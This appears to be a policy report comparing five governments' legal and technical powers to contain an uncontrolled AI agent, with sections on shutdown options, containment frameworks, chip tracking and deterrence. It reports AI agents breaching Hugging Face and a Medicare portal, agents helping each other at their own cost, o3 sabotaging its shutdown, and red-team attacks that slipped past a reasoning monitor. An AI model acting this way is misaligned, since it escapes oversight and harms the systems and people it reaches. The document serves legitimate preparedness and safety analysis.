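China's National Emergency Response Plan, as revised in February 2025, lists AI security among the areas that need monitoring and prevention, alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and data security (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). Zhang and colleagues read this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes on the scale of a natural disaster. President Xi Jinping's April 2025 remarks to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, support this reading. He said the country needed early warning and emergency response systems for AI. Still, listing AI security as a hazard does not specify what officials would do about an uncontrolled agent.

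The plan belongs to a structure called "One Plan, Three Systems", which China has built up since the early 2000s. The "plan" is the set of emergency plans. The three "systems" are the institutions that respond, the procedures they follow and the laws that authorise them. The Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases:

1. prevention and preparedness;
2. monitoring and early warning;
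3. response and rescue;
4. recovery and reconstruction.

Under the same law, the local government normally takes charge of an emergency in its area. If the emergency crosses a boundary, responsibility passes to the next level of government that covers all the affected areas. This suits a flood, which spreads from one area to its neighbours. But an AI agent could be active in several provinces within minutes, so responsibility would have to pass to the State Council, China's cabinet, almost at once. Having these rules gives China an advantage over countries that would have to improvise a chain of command, provided that local officials quickly recognise the incident as national.

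TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, filled in some of the technical detail in September 2025 with emergency guidelines for generative AI services. The guidelines apply the four phases to AI companies and define four levels of severity for incidents. They also sort incidents into ten categories, including cyberattacks generated by AI and tampering with models. Companies are supposed to prepare for incidents, monitor a model's inputs and outputs automatically, and review their own performance afterward.

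TC260 also publishes the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework with CNCERT, the national computer emergency team. The September 2025 version adds preventing loss of control to its principles and calls for more agreement on tackling the risk together. Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's measures so far mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. Regulators require developers to assess public models before release, but largely for political values, discrimination and reliability.

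They recommend that China require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to safety measures if a model reaches a set threshold. They compare this to building codes that prevent fires. The Chinese state also has strong powers to respond to an uncontrolled agent that is already active. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, can order a company that breaks the rules on generative AI to suspend its service. With the State Council's approval, the authorities can also restrict network communications in a particular area to deal with a major public security incident.

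After riots in 2009, Chinese authorities cut most of the Xinjiang region off from the internet for about ten months. This is evidence that China can impose and sustain a very broad shutdown, but not that officials could find and remove one agent in a busy cloud data centre without stopping everything else. Zhang and colleagues write that much of the technical work behind the four phases remains to be done.

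Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, also signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves but has not published the results. Chinese officials may have seen them, but foreign governments, which would be just as interested, have to guess what the tests found.

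### The European Union

The European Commission has the most detailed legal powers over the companies that build general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed it to demand access to a model's source code when it evaluates the model. It can then ask the developer to reduce a serious risk the evaluation reveals, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses.

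These powers are strongest before an emergency. If officials learned that a company's controls were failing, they could force it to improve them or keep the model off the European market. The Commission may also talk to the developer before it requests a measure, which is sensible when the facts are in dispute. But an attack as fast as the one on Hugging Face would leave little time for talks.

The powers also apply to a product and the company that supplies it. Withdrawing a model from the European market would stop European customers from using it, but copies in Virginia or Singapore would keep running. An uncontrolled agent has no supplier who could recall it. If the agent were using a data centre in Frankfurt, German authorities would have to order the servers disconnected, acting under German law, because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states.

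According to Zhang and colleagues, the Code of Practice asks developers to sort their models into levels of risk and to define at least one level that no current model has reached. Developers must also estimate when they expect a model to reach that level. An honest estimate could give officials months to prepare for a model that might be able to evade control. Evading control is one of the four main risks in the Code.

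The EU has a separate crisis plan for large cyberattacks, which the member states updated in June 2025. Technical teams exchange information, a network of national cyber authorities called EU-CyCLONe coordinates the response, and ministers take the political decisions through the Council. The country holding the Council presidency chairs the ministers' discussions, so the chair changes every six months. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, tests parts of the system in a large exercise every two years. The 2024 exercise simulated attacks on energy companies. Officials practised coordinating across borders, which they would also need to do against an AI agent. The exercise did not test the Commission's new powers over AI developers, which had not yet begun to apply.

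### Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is one of the world's most experienced government bodies for testing AI. It examines models before and after release, but developers give it access voluntarily, and it is not a regulator, so it cannot block a release or fine a company. No British law lets the government stop a frontier model. The Labour government came to office in 2024 promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but it has not made them law.

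The institute would still be valuable in an emergency. In its own tests, its staff have seen agents overstep their instructions, which few officials anywhere have. Ministers would need people who could quickly tell them whether an attacking agent was likely to hide, spread or stop when its task ended.

Ministers have broad emergency powers even though Britain has no AI law. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, they can make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare in Britain. This includes damage caused by disruption to communications or to supplies of water, energy or money. Regulations can prohibit activities and allow the authorities to take over or destroy property. Ministers could therefore probably order a British data centre to shut down, whether a person or an AI system was using it. They must show that the need is urgent and that existing law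 is not enough. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.

Another law, the Communications Act of 2003, lets a minister direct Ofcom, the communications regulator, to suspend or restrict a network provider to protect public safety or national security. This power is closer to the American one over communications, but does not depend on a threat of war.

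Nobody has used these emergency regulations in a real crisis of this kind. Ministers did not use them even during the Covid-19 pandemic, when they had weeks to write a new law for Parliament to pass instead. If an AI agent were moving through water and power companies, ministers might have only hours, and officials would have to find out which servers to name in the order.

Britain's 2023 National Risk Register classed AI as a chronic, or long-term, risk and dealt separately with sudden emergencies such as cyberattacks. In a crisis, ministers would meet in the COBR committee, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. The work on serious AI incidents that the AI minister announced in October 2026 suggests the government no longer sees the risk as only long-term. Operation ALBISTON SHADOW, the home defence exercise planned for 2027, could show whether the institute's specialists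 would join crisis meetings in time.

### Australia

The breach of Australia's Medicare portal prompted the most specific set of reforms. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a rapid review with the national cyber coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute, the Office of AI and Services Australia. According to the title of its *Terms of Reference*, the review covered the government's arrangements for "an AI-driven cyber incident". On 10 November 2026 the government published 18 recommendations and accepted all of them.

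News reports made the result sound firmer than the text. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that Australia would require AI companies to report immediately when a model goes out of control. The third recommendation, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes it, asks the government only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Three of the recommendations bear most closely on the powers that officials would have:

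- **Recommendation 3** covers reports of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving agents.
- **Recommendation 4** asks officials to explore ways of encouraging prompt reports, including reports of near misses. One option is to protect companies that come forward. Australia already limits how agencies can use information that companies volunteer about a cyberattack.
- **Recommendation 8** asks several departments to consider changing the criminal law. The options include penalties for extreme breaches of regulation and a new offence for a developer that "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent" harmful conduct by its model.

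Accepting a recommendation to consider something does not commit the government to doing it. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published text creates no new duty and sets no starting date. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that ministers went further at their press conference, promising a regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks.

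The timetable has become less certain. In September Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, wanted to introduce bills before the end of 2026 and pass them in early 2027, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). By November the government planned to introduce its legislation in 2027, Bot Mutiny reports. On 20 November the regulator was still a plan, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026).

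Even a fully established regulator would mostly act before or after an attack. During one, Australia's government can already use an unusually direct law, the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018. If an incident seriously threatens the country and the owner of an affected asset is unwilling or unable to respond, the home affairs minister can authorise an order telling the owner what to do. If the prime minister and the defence minister agree, the home affairs minister can also ask the Australian Signals Directorate to intervene in the owner's systems during a serious cyber incident. Some data centres count as critical infrastructure. The law would not have helped much with the Medicare breach, because the damage was minor and the agent's model was running on OpenAI's machines outside Australia.

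According to Information Age, Defence Minister Richard Marles said that the review had found very good cybersecurity protections and that the responsible agencies were "among the best in the world at what they do". Outsiders cannot check this because the government has withheld the full report, apparently for national security reasons. In an earlier public audit, in 2024, the national auditor found that Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal, had only "partly effective" arrangements for managing cyber incidents. The agency was not well placed to keep its services going or restore them after a major breach, according to Information Age's *govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*.

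Services Australia accepted ten recommendations from the audit and may have improved since. The audit report also shows why written plans are poor evidence of readiness. In a government survey cited by the audit office (ANAO), 82 per cent of the agencies covered said they had an incident response plan, but they were assessing themselves, and an agency can have a plan that no one has practised. The slow progress of OpenAI's warning through the government in September 2026 is better evidence of how ready the government was.

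Some evidence suggests that companies have responded faster since then. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company now watches its models in real time during tests. He said this had allowed it to warn the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, Infobae reports. The inquiry had only his account of how the new monitoring works, but 48 hours is a large improvement on the Medicare case.

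### Powers that depend on knowing the attacker

Players in RAND's exercise could not decide how to respond until they knew who had attacked. Governments face a similar problem with many legal powers, which they can use only after establishing certain facts.

| Power | What officials must establish | Could they use it before identifying the attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| US wartime power over wire communications | A war or threat of war | Doubtful |
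| US emergency economic powers | A threat that comes largely from abroad | Only with good evidence of a foreign source |
| US court warrant | Grounds to believe a crime has occurred, and which machines to search | Yes |
| Chinese limits on networks | A major public security incident | Yes |
| EU power to restrict or withdraw a model | Which model and which developer | No |
| British emergency regulations | Serious, urgent danger that existing law cannot deal with | Yes |
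| Australian orders to infrastructure owners | A serious threat through an asset in Australia, and an owner who is unwilling or unable to act | Yes |

In the Hugging Face attack, the European Commission would not have known which developer to approach until OpenAI recognised the agents as its own. An American president who suspected China could have found a legal basis for economic measures more easily than one who correctly suspected an American laboratory. Powers that depend on the damage done, such as Britain's and Australia's, would have been available from the start if the attack had been serious enough.

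The United States could copy this feature. Congress could allow a designated official to order the isolation of particular servers for a few days when an attack endangers lives or essential services, whatever its source. The main objection is that a government might use such a law to punish a company it disliked, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes that worry reasonable. Short time limits and a requirement for legislative approval, as in Britain, could guard against this, as could quick review by a judge. Without a law, a frightened government would probably act anyway and look for legal authority later, which would give companies less protection.

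Every government here has diplomats and a cyber agency with foreign contacts, but it is difficult for a government to admit that an agent built in its country has entered somebody else's systems. In the Medicare case, that message came from OpenAI rather than a government. America's Super Intelligence Force has announced contacts only with domestic groups and companies. Each country with frontier developers could make a simple improvement by naming one office to pass on such warnings at any hour.

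### The five governments compared

In the table, "practised" refers to emergencies caused by an AI system or to the nearest public equivalent.

| | United States | China | European Union | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Does an emergency plan mention AI?** | The AI Action Plan recommends adding AI to cyber response playbooks | Yes, in the national plan of February 2025 | The AI Code covers loss of control; a general plan covers large cyberattacks | The 2023 risk register lists AI as a long-term risk | General cyber arrangements, with changes under way since the review |
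| **Who leads?** | The president; the FBI, CISA and intelligence agencies divide the work in a cyber incident | Local government at first, the State Council in a national emergency | Member states, with the Council presidency coordinating | Ministers, through COBR | Ministers, with the national cyber coordinator |
| **Who may order a shutdown?** | No official has a clear general power; courts can issue warrants | The internet regulator for AI services; the State Council must approve regional network limits | The Commission can have a model withdrawn from the market; national authorities deal with data centres | Ministers, through emergency regulations | The home affairs minister can authorise orders to critical infrastructure in Australia |
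| **Have they practised?** | Officials have rehearsed attacks by people using AI | No public evidence of an exercise with an uncontrolled agent | Cyber exercises every two years | Large home defence exercise planned for 2027 | The Medicare breach was a real but minor test |
| **Who contacts other governments?** | The State Department and cyber agencies | The foreign ministry, and CNCERT on technical matters | The Commission and member states | The Foreign Office and the National Cyber Security Centre | The foreign ministry and the Australian Signals Directorate |

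## Could an AI system that had spread be shut down?

A developer can stop an AI system within minutes if it runs on the developer's own servers. Nobody has shown how to stop one that runs on unknown machines in several countries, and the few measures that might reach all those machines would do enormous harm to people. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that no single off switch exists, because a powerful model runs on many computers at once. President Trump, however, has said of dangerous robots that people will "always have something to stop them".

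### From one account to a whole network

Responders would normally start with the narrowest measure that could work and widen it if the system kept operating. The speeds in the table are rough estimates for organisations that have prepared.

| Measure | What responders must know | Who must cooperate | Speed | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend accounts and credentials | Which ones the agent is using | The services that issued them | Seconds to minutes | The work of anyone who shares them |
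| Stop the model at its developer | Which model it is, and that it still runs there | The developer | Minutes to hours | Every product that relies on the model |
| Isolate a data centre | Which building the agent is using | The operator and its network suppliers | Hours | The services of every other customer there |
| Switch off selected cyber-physical systems | Which machines are affected, and how each can stop safely | Manufacturers and owners | Hours to weeks | Transport, deliveries, factories, care work |
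| Cut network segments | Which addresses or regions the agent is using | Internet and mobile companies, usually under government orders | Hours to days | Payments, telephones, hospitals and the response itself |

An agent working on other people's machines usually needs credentials, so cancelling them is the quickest way to limit it. MuleSoft, a Salesforce-owned software company, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch for this purpose. An operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account, and the software then blocks the agent's credentials. MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to get around it, but Axios cites no independent test. An organization whose systems an agent has broken into can also cancel the agent's access, as Hugging Face did, but the agent keeps running elsewhere.

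After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI changed its rules for stopping agents that run on its own machines. A monitoring system reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to dangerous behaviour. Staff let the test continue after the June alert, but they must now pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, and that it eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without any human decision.

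The rule helps only if the monitoring detects a problem. Anthropic tested its monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6, a model it has since superseded, with 40 simulated attacks. Axios reports that over ten trials, the monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20 of them. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. These were deliberate attempts to defeat the monitoring, so the results do not show how much real misbehaviour it misses.

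Isolating a data centre means cutting its connections to the outside world. The operator can leave the machines running, which preserves evidence, or cut the power, which stops the agent at once but loses whatever was only in the machines' memory. Keating (2026) notes in the Vox article *How to kill a rogue AI* that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres, so isolating one may not be enough.

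Some cyber-physical systems are dangerous when they stop. A malfunctioning robot in a crowded square can stand still, but a drone needs somewhere to land. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), therefore proposes an order of priorities for a robot that is shutting down: avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, then move to a safe place and wait for repair. It suggests that regulators could require a receiver for a safe-shutdown signal and an encrypted channel that only authorised people can use. Manufacturers could also leave out abilities a robot does not need. A robot vacuum cleaner can do little harm if misused, whereas a humanoid robot can do a great deal. But the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful, and the paper finds few, if any, restrictions without an economic cost.

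Cutting network segments stops an agent from reaching new machines and its copies from coordinating, but it does not remove the agent from machines it is already using. It can also disrupt essential services. In July 2022 a faulty update at Rogers, a large Canadian network company, cut off more than 12 million customers. Card payments failed across the country and some people could not reach the emergency services. Responders to an AI attack would need the same networks to organise their work.

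### Known servers and unknown machines

In July 2026, OpenAI knew where its models were running and had the right to stop them without anyone's permission. If an uncontrolled agent copied itself to rented and stolen machines in several countries, responders would have to find every machine, identify its owner and obtain a separate legal order in each country. They would also have to do this faster than the agent could copy itself.

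A partial shutdown may not last, because the remaining copies can keep multiplying. Suppose a system has 10,000 copies, their number doubles every day, and responders remove 99 per cent of them in one operation. The remaining 100 copies would grow back to 10,000 in less than a week. If responders remove a fraction *f* of the copies once, the number recovers after log₂(1/(1 − *f*)) doublings, which is 6.6 for 99 per cent and only 10 for 99.9 per cent. Responders would have to remove more than half of the copies every day to make the number shrink steadily. Slowing the copying helps as much as finding more copies. If a network cut lengthened the doubling time to a month, the number would take more than six months to recover from the same 99 per cent operation.

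The numbers are invented and probably overstate how hard it would be to contain the largest models, which need expensive specialised chips. A shortage of suitable machines would slow the copying and give responders fewer places to search. Smaller models would be harder to contain because far more machines can run them. A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them for anyone to download.

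### Three extreme options

RAND has also examined what the US government could do by itself if an AI system had spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, November 2025) assumes that the system is an imminent and catastrophic threat to humanity or to the survival of the US government. It considers three options that could have a global effect at short notice. Vermeer told Vox that people discussing such scenarios "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities", and his paper tests whether they are.

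**A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse.** The United States would explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth to try to ruin the hardware the AI system depends on. The fastest part of the pulse induces a high voltage in wires and circuits. Its field peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna and destroy small components connected to it.

But buildings weaken the pulse. Windowless metal walls reduce the field about tenfold, and large computing centres may be among the better-shielded buildings. The only way to find out how much equipment would fail is to set off a real pulse. A single explosion produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to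 recover.

The collateral harm could be worse than the attack. A slower part of the pulse could wreck power grids, and people would lose the electricity, computers and telephones they needed to fight any part of the AI system that survived. The attack would look like a nuclear first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold. If officials knew where the system was, they could instead cut the power to the data centres running it.

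**A global internet shutdown.** This would aim to stop the system from spreading and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer looks at three methods:

- **Routing.** Networks tell one another which routes lead to which addresses. If the small group of companies that run the internet's backbone all withdrew their routes, most of the internet would become unreachable. The US government would need control of nearly all of these companies at the same moment, and most are probably based abroad. Automatic safeguards might also reverse the change.
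- **Names.** The domain name system translates a website's name into a numerical address. Twelve organisations operate the 13 root servers at the top of the system, and nine of these organisations have headquarters in the United States, which makes this the easier option politically. But other servers keep local copies of the information, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. Vermeer also doubts that a capable AI system would need names, which exist for people's convenience.
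- **Physical connections.** Workers would disconnect the exchanges where networks meet and the undersea cables between continents. There are more than 1,000 exchanges and more than 600 active or planned cables, along with satellites and private links. Thousands of people at hundreds of sites would have to take part, and traffic would probably slow rather than stop.

Even a successful internet shutdown would leave the AI system on the machines it had already reached, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet. The shutdown would also disrupt industrial controls, banking, traffic management and emergency services, and the harm would grow the longer it lasted.

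Two kinds of specialised AI, neither of which exists, might be used against an uncontrolled system. One, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread from machine to machine and use up computing power, leaving less for the uncontrolled system. The other, a "hunter/killer" AI, would find the system and delete it. Both would have to break into other people's computers.

The main difficulty with a hunter/killer AI is that it must be free enough to defeat an unconstrained opponent and also remain under human control. Vermeer suspects that these requirements may be incompatible. The hunter would have one large advantage, since governments could give it whole data centres, while its target would have only the computing power it had seized. But if the hunter escaped control too, there would be two uncontrolled systems. An off switch for the digital vermin would reduce that danger, though the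 opponent might find and use it.

Vermeer considers specialised AI the most likely of the three options to work, but also calls it highly speculative. He suggests layering the options, starting with specialised AI, then network measures and, only as a last resort, the electromagnetic pulse. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to defeat a system that has spread worldwide, that governments should coordinate their plans before a crisis, and that prevention matters most.

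His pessimism applies to measures that one country takes alone and at short notice. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, and he expects coordinated local and national action to work better than a single global action. So the paper is good evidence against relying on a last-minute rescue, but it does not show that containment is hopeless.

### Matching the response to the danger

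Gruetzemacher, one of the two peer reviewers of Vermeer's paper, offers a way to choose between narrow and drastic measures. His May 2026 framework has three classes of containment, each with different measures for accidents and for systems that resist.

| Class | Effect on infrastructure | If the system resists | If it is an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Limited to one facility at most | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI countermeasures | Automatic off switches, closed test environments, human checkpoints |
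| 1 | Serious restrictions | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, an international response | Emergency orders from regulators, separation of national networks |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdown of power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

Suspending accounts, stopping a model and isolating one data centre all belong in Class 0. Gruetzemacher expects a sudden jump from there to Class 1. An incident that extends beyond one data centre would probably involve many cooperating agents or scattered copies, so closing two or three data centres is unlikely to be enough.

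The automatic measures for accidents resemble the circuit breakers that halt share trading in a crash or shut down a nuclear reactor when it leaves its safe range. If a breaker fails, it should disconnect the system. Gruetzemacher generally opposes automatic triggers for Class 2, because a false alarm could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people.

Vermeer proposes that officials use a class of containment only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the containment itself would cause. This is a sensible starting point, but it assumes that the alarm is real and that the measure works. The test for acting on an alert allows for doubt about both, because it multiplies the chance of a real threat by the further damage the measure would prevent, and compares the result with the harm from acting. If officials are 50 per cent sure of the threat and think an internet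 shutdown would prevent a fifth of the damage, the threatened damage would have to be more than ten times the harm from the shutdown to justify it. Vermeer's doubts about effectiveness therefore raise the threshold for extreme measures considerably.

After containment, responders have to remove the threat before they lift the restrictions. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting machines in a restricted "safe mode" while specialists check them. He would also use hunter/killer AI at this stage, whereas Vermeer would use it first. The hunter/killer AI cannot travel over networks that are down, but leaving them up lets the system keep spreading during the hunt. Gruetzemacher's order seems better when the system is spreading quickly, if people can deliver the hunting software another way.

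Much of the framework concerns resilience, which has two parts. One is making sure that people can still regain control. For example, power stations could have physical off switches that no software can override, and restarting a station could require two people to be present. Robots could stop working unless they regularly received a coded authorisation from equipment under human control. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* summarises the reasoning, which comes from a RAND report: even a superintelligent system would have to obey the limits of computation and physics, so a defence built on those limits does not have to outsmart it.

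The other part is to make a shutdown survivable by securing supplies of food, medicine and electricity. Leaders would be more willing to order a necessary shutdown if they knew people could live through it. These supplies would also help after a war or an ordinary cyberattack, so they are the easiest part of the framework to justify. Gruetzemacher calls resilience politically tractable because it does not require anyone to slow AI development. But he writes that no state has acted on research into feeding people after a catastrophe, and that it is unclear which organisation could run such an ambitious programme. He leaves detection, verification and international coordination largely to later work, though an attack across borders would depend on all three.

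### Limiting what AI systems can reach

Because containment is so difficult, the *Loss of Control Playbook* by Stix and colleagues concentrates on what people give an AI system before anything goes wrong. Researchers do not agree on which abilities make a model dangerous or how strong those abilities must be. The playbook avoids that dispute by having an organisation control three things about each system:

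- **Deployment context** is the system's task and the place where it works. An AI system that transcribes old military documents is much less risky than one that helps select military targets. The playbook rules out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.
- **Affordances** are the means a system has of affecting the world, such as internet access, an email account or the ability to run code. An organisation should ask whether the task really needs each one.
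- **Permissions** are what the system may do with those means. A system might be able to read posts on a social media site but not be allowed to publish any.

An organisation could apply these limits today. For example, a hospital could let an AI system suggest staff rotas without giving it access to patient records or letting it change the rotas itself. If the system malfunctioned, the hospital could ignore its bad suggestions instead of facing an emergency. This protection works the same way whether the cause is a software fault or a harmful goal.

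Stix and colleagues acknowledge that restrictions make a system less useful, which adds to the pressure to relax them. They also acknowledge that future systems might persuade people to grant them more access, or find a way past the limits. The 2026 incidents suggest that limits need to be checked as well as written down, since OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### Tracking advanced chips

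Governments could find scattered copies of a large model more easily if they knew where the world's advanced chips were. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) argues that the United States does not know where even American chips are. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies.

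The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies to build a security mechanism into advanced AI chips before exporting them. The mechanism might verify a chip's location by having it check in periodically with a server. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act*, a draft of the bill, directs the Commerce Department to set the standards. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved the bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. In May 2026, the Senate passed a separate bill to reward people who report chip smuggling, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026).

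A server can check a chip's location by sending it a request and timing the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives ten milliseconds after the request was sent, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. This can show that a chip is not on another continent, but cannot identify the building. Dorsey notes that the technique has already worked in a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips.

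The bill is meant to stop chip smuggling to China. In one case, prosecutors charged three people in March with conspiring to send China $2.5 billion worth of chips, NBC News reported in June 2026. Some industry groups fear that the rules would hurt sales abroad. The bill has two large gaps as a way to contain an AI system. It covers only exports, so chips that stay in the United States would be exempt, and a chip's location does not reveal what is running on it. A tracking system would still give investigators a list of places to ask about.

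A 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, would require chips to have a valid licence to operate, so withholding the licence would shut them down wherever they were. Axios reports that similar technology exists but would need strengthening to withstand determined attempts to bypass it. All countries with access to advanced chips would also have to coordinate to ensure that every such chip had the mechanism.

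### Could shutdown plans do harm themselves?

Governments have abused shutdowns before. In January 2011 Egypt's government cut off almost the whole country's internet for about five days during mass protests. A government with a plan for an AI emergency could use it against demonstrators or a rival's businesses and claim that an AI agent had spread. Outsiders would struggle to disprove the claim, since much of the evidence would be secret. Chip licences would give whoever issued them similar power over foreign countries. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says location checks can protect privacy without enabling government surveillance. That may be true of a check that measures only a signal's delay, but it does not address the potential for abuse of a remote off switch.

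Accidents are at least as likely as abuse. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. The company's software had deep access to those machines because it was meant to protect them. A switch that could stop every delivery robot or AI chip in a country would carry the same risk, and it would also attract attackers. Similarly, if authorisations expire, a fault at the issuing office could stop every machine waiting for a renewal.

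These dangers come mainly from building new means of control into machines, and much less from planning how to use existing controls. A list of data centre operators' emergency numbers, or an agreed procedure for disconnecting one building, gives a government little new power. Planning can also prevent harm, because officials who know how to isolate one data centre are less likely to cut off a whole region in a panic. Remote switches in ordinary products need a much stronger justification. Governments that require them could limit each switch to one kind of machine, have two people approve its use, and test it regularly on a small scale.

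Unlike the other options, nuclear ones are dangerous even to plan. If a rival learned that the United States was preparing to explode warheads above foreign countries to stop an AI system, it could reasonably treat the plan as a cover for a first strike. Vermeer also doubts that the electromagnetic pulse would work, so the danger of preparing one seems greater than the likely benefit.

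## Can an AI system be deterred, bargained with or held responsible?

If a government cannot count on shutting down an AI system that has spread, it might try to influence what the system does. States influence one another with threats, deals and legal claims. Threats and legal claims work on the states and companies that build and run AI agents, but hardly at all on an uncontrolled agent. Bargaining with an AI system might work under some conditions, but the case for it is theoretical.

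### Four conditions for deterrence

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by changing what it expects to happen if it does. The opponent must be identifiable, value something the threat can affect, and understand and believe the threat.

An uncontrolled agent is hard to identify. While nobody knew whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, the company had no one to threaten. An uncontrolled agent may also run as thousands of copies, and a government that deletes one cannot assume that the others will notice or change course.

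It is also unclear what an agent values. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in most trials of one experiment, which suggests that threatening shutdown could influence some models. But some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack risked their own test results to help the others, so threatening them individually would probably have achieved little.

The threat of shutdown may fail to deter even an agent that clearly tries to avoid it. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that punishment adds nothing if the system already expects people to shut it down. Suppose a break-in is worth 100 to an agent and responders have a 90 per cent chance of deleting the agent before it succeeds. Trying is then worth 10 on average. If officials intend to delete the agent whatever it does, holding back is worth nothing, so the agent might as well try. The threat works only if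 holding back is worth more than 10 to the agent, or in general more than (1 − *q*)*V*, where *V* is the value of the break-in and *q* is the chance of deletion.

Understanding a threat is the easiest condition for an AI agent to meet, because a language model can read one in almost any major language. The threat still has to reach the agent in time, and the attack on Hugging Face moved much faster than the warning about Medicare did. The players in RAND's exercise asked for rules of engagement, and a government without such rules would struggle to tell an agent which actions would bring a response.

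The agent also has to believe the threat. A capable agent could read Vermeer's doubts about stopping a system that had spread worldwide. It might also mistake a real warning for part of a test, since developers often test models with invented emergencies. Any threat also implies a promise that officials will spare the agent if it stops, and the agent would have to believe that too.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller sets out three ways to avert an attack, taken from deterrence theory. A defender can make the attack likely to fail (denial), threaten to retaliate (punishment) or make peace more attractive (reassurance). Mueller was writing about states that might attack each other's AI projects, but the distinction is also useful for AI agents. Punishment and reassurance depend on what the opponent believes,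 whereas a well-protected server keeps an agent out whether or not the agent has weighed its chances. Against an uncontrolled agent, a government should therefore rely mainly on denial, which amounts to ordinary cyberdefence.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known theory of deterrence in this field concerns states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds, and that each state holds back because it expects this.

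Rivals have two reasons to intervene. If the project succeeds, its owner might be able to dictate to everyone else, and if its owner loses control of the system, every country is in danger. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating responses that begins with espionage and moves to covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or making chips fail more often. The later steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power stations, then physical strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They compare the covert steps to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

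*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that burying a data centre would not protect it well. Construction could take three to five times as long, the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and spies or insiders could still get in. The paper concludes that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the AI superpowers, although keeping it stable would take work. It recommends that states agree on what each rung of the escalation ladder means, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals do not attack a data centre that only runs consumer services.

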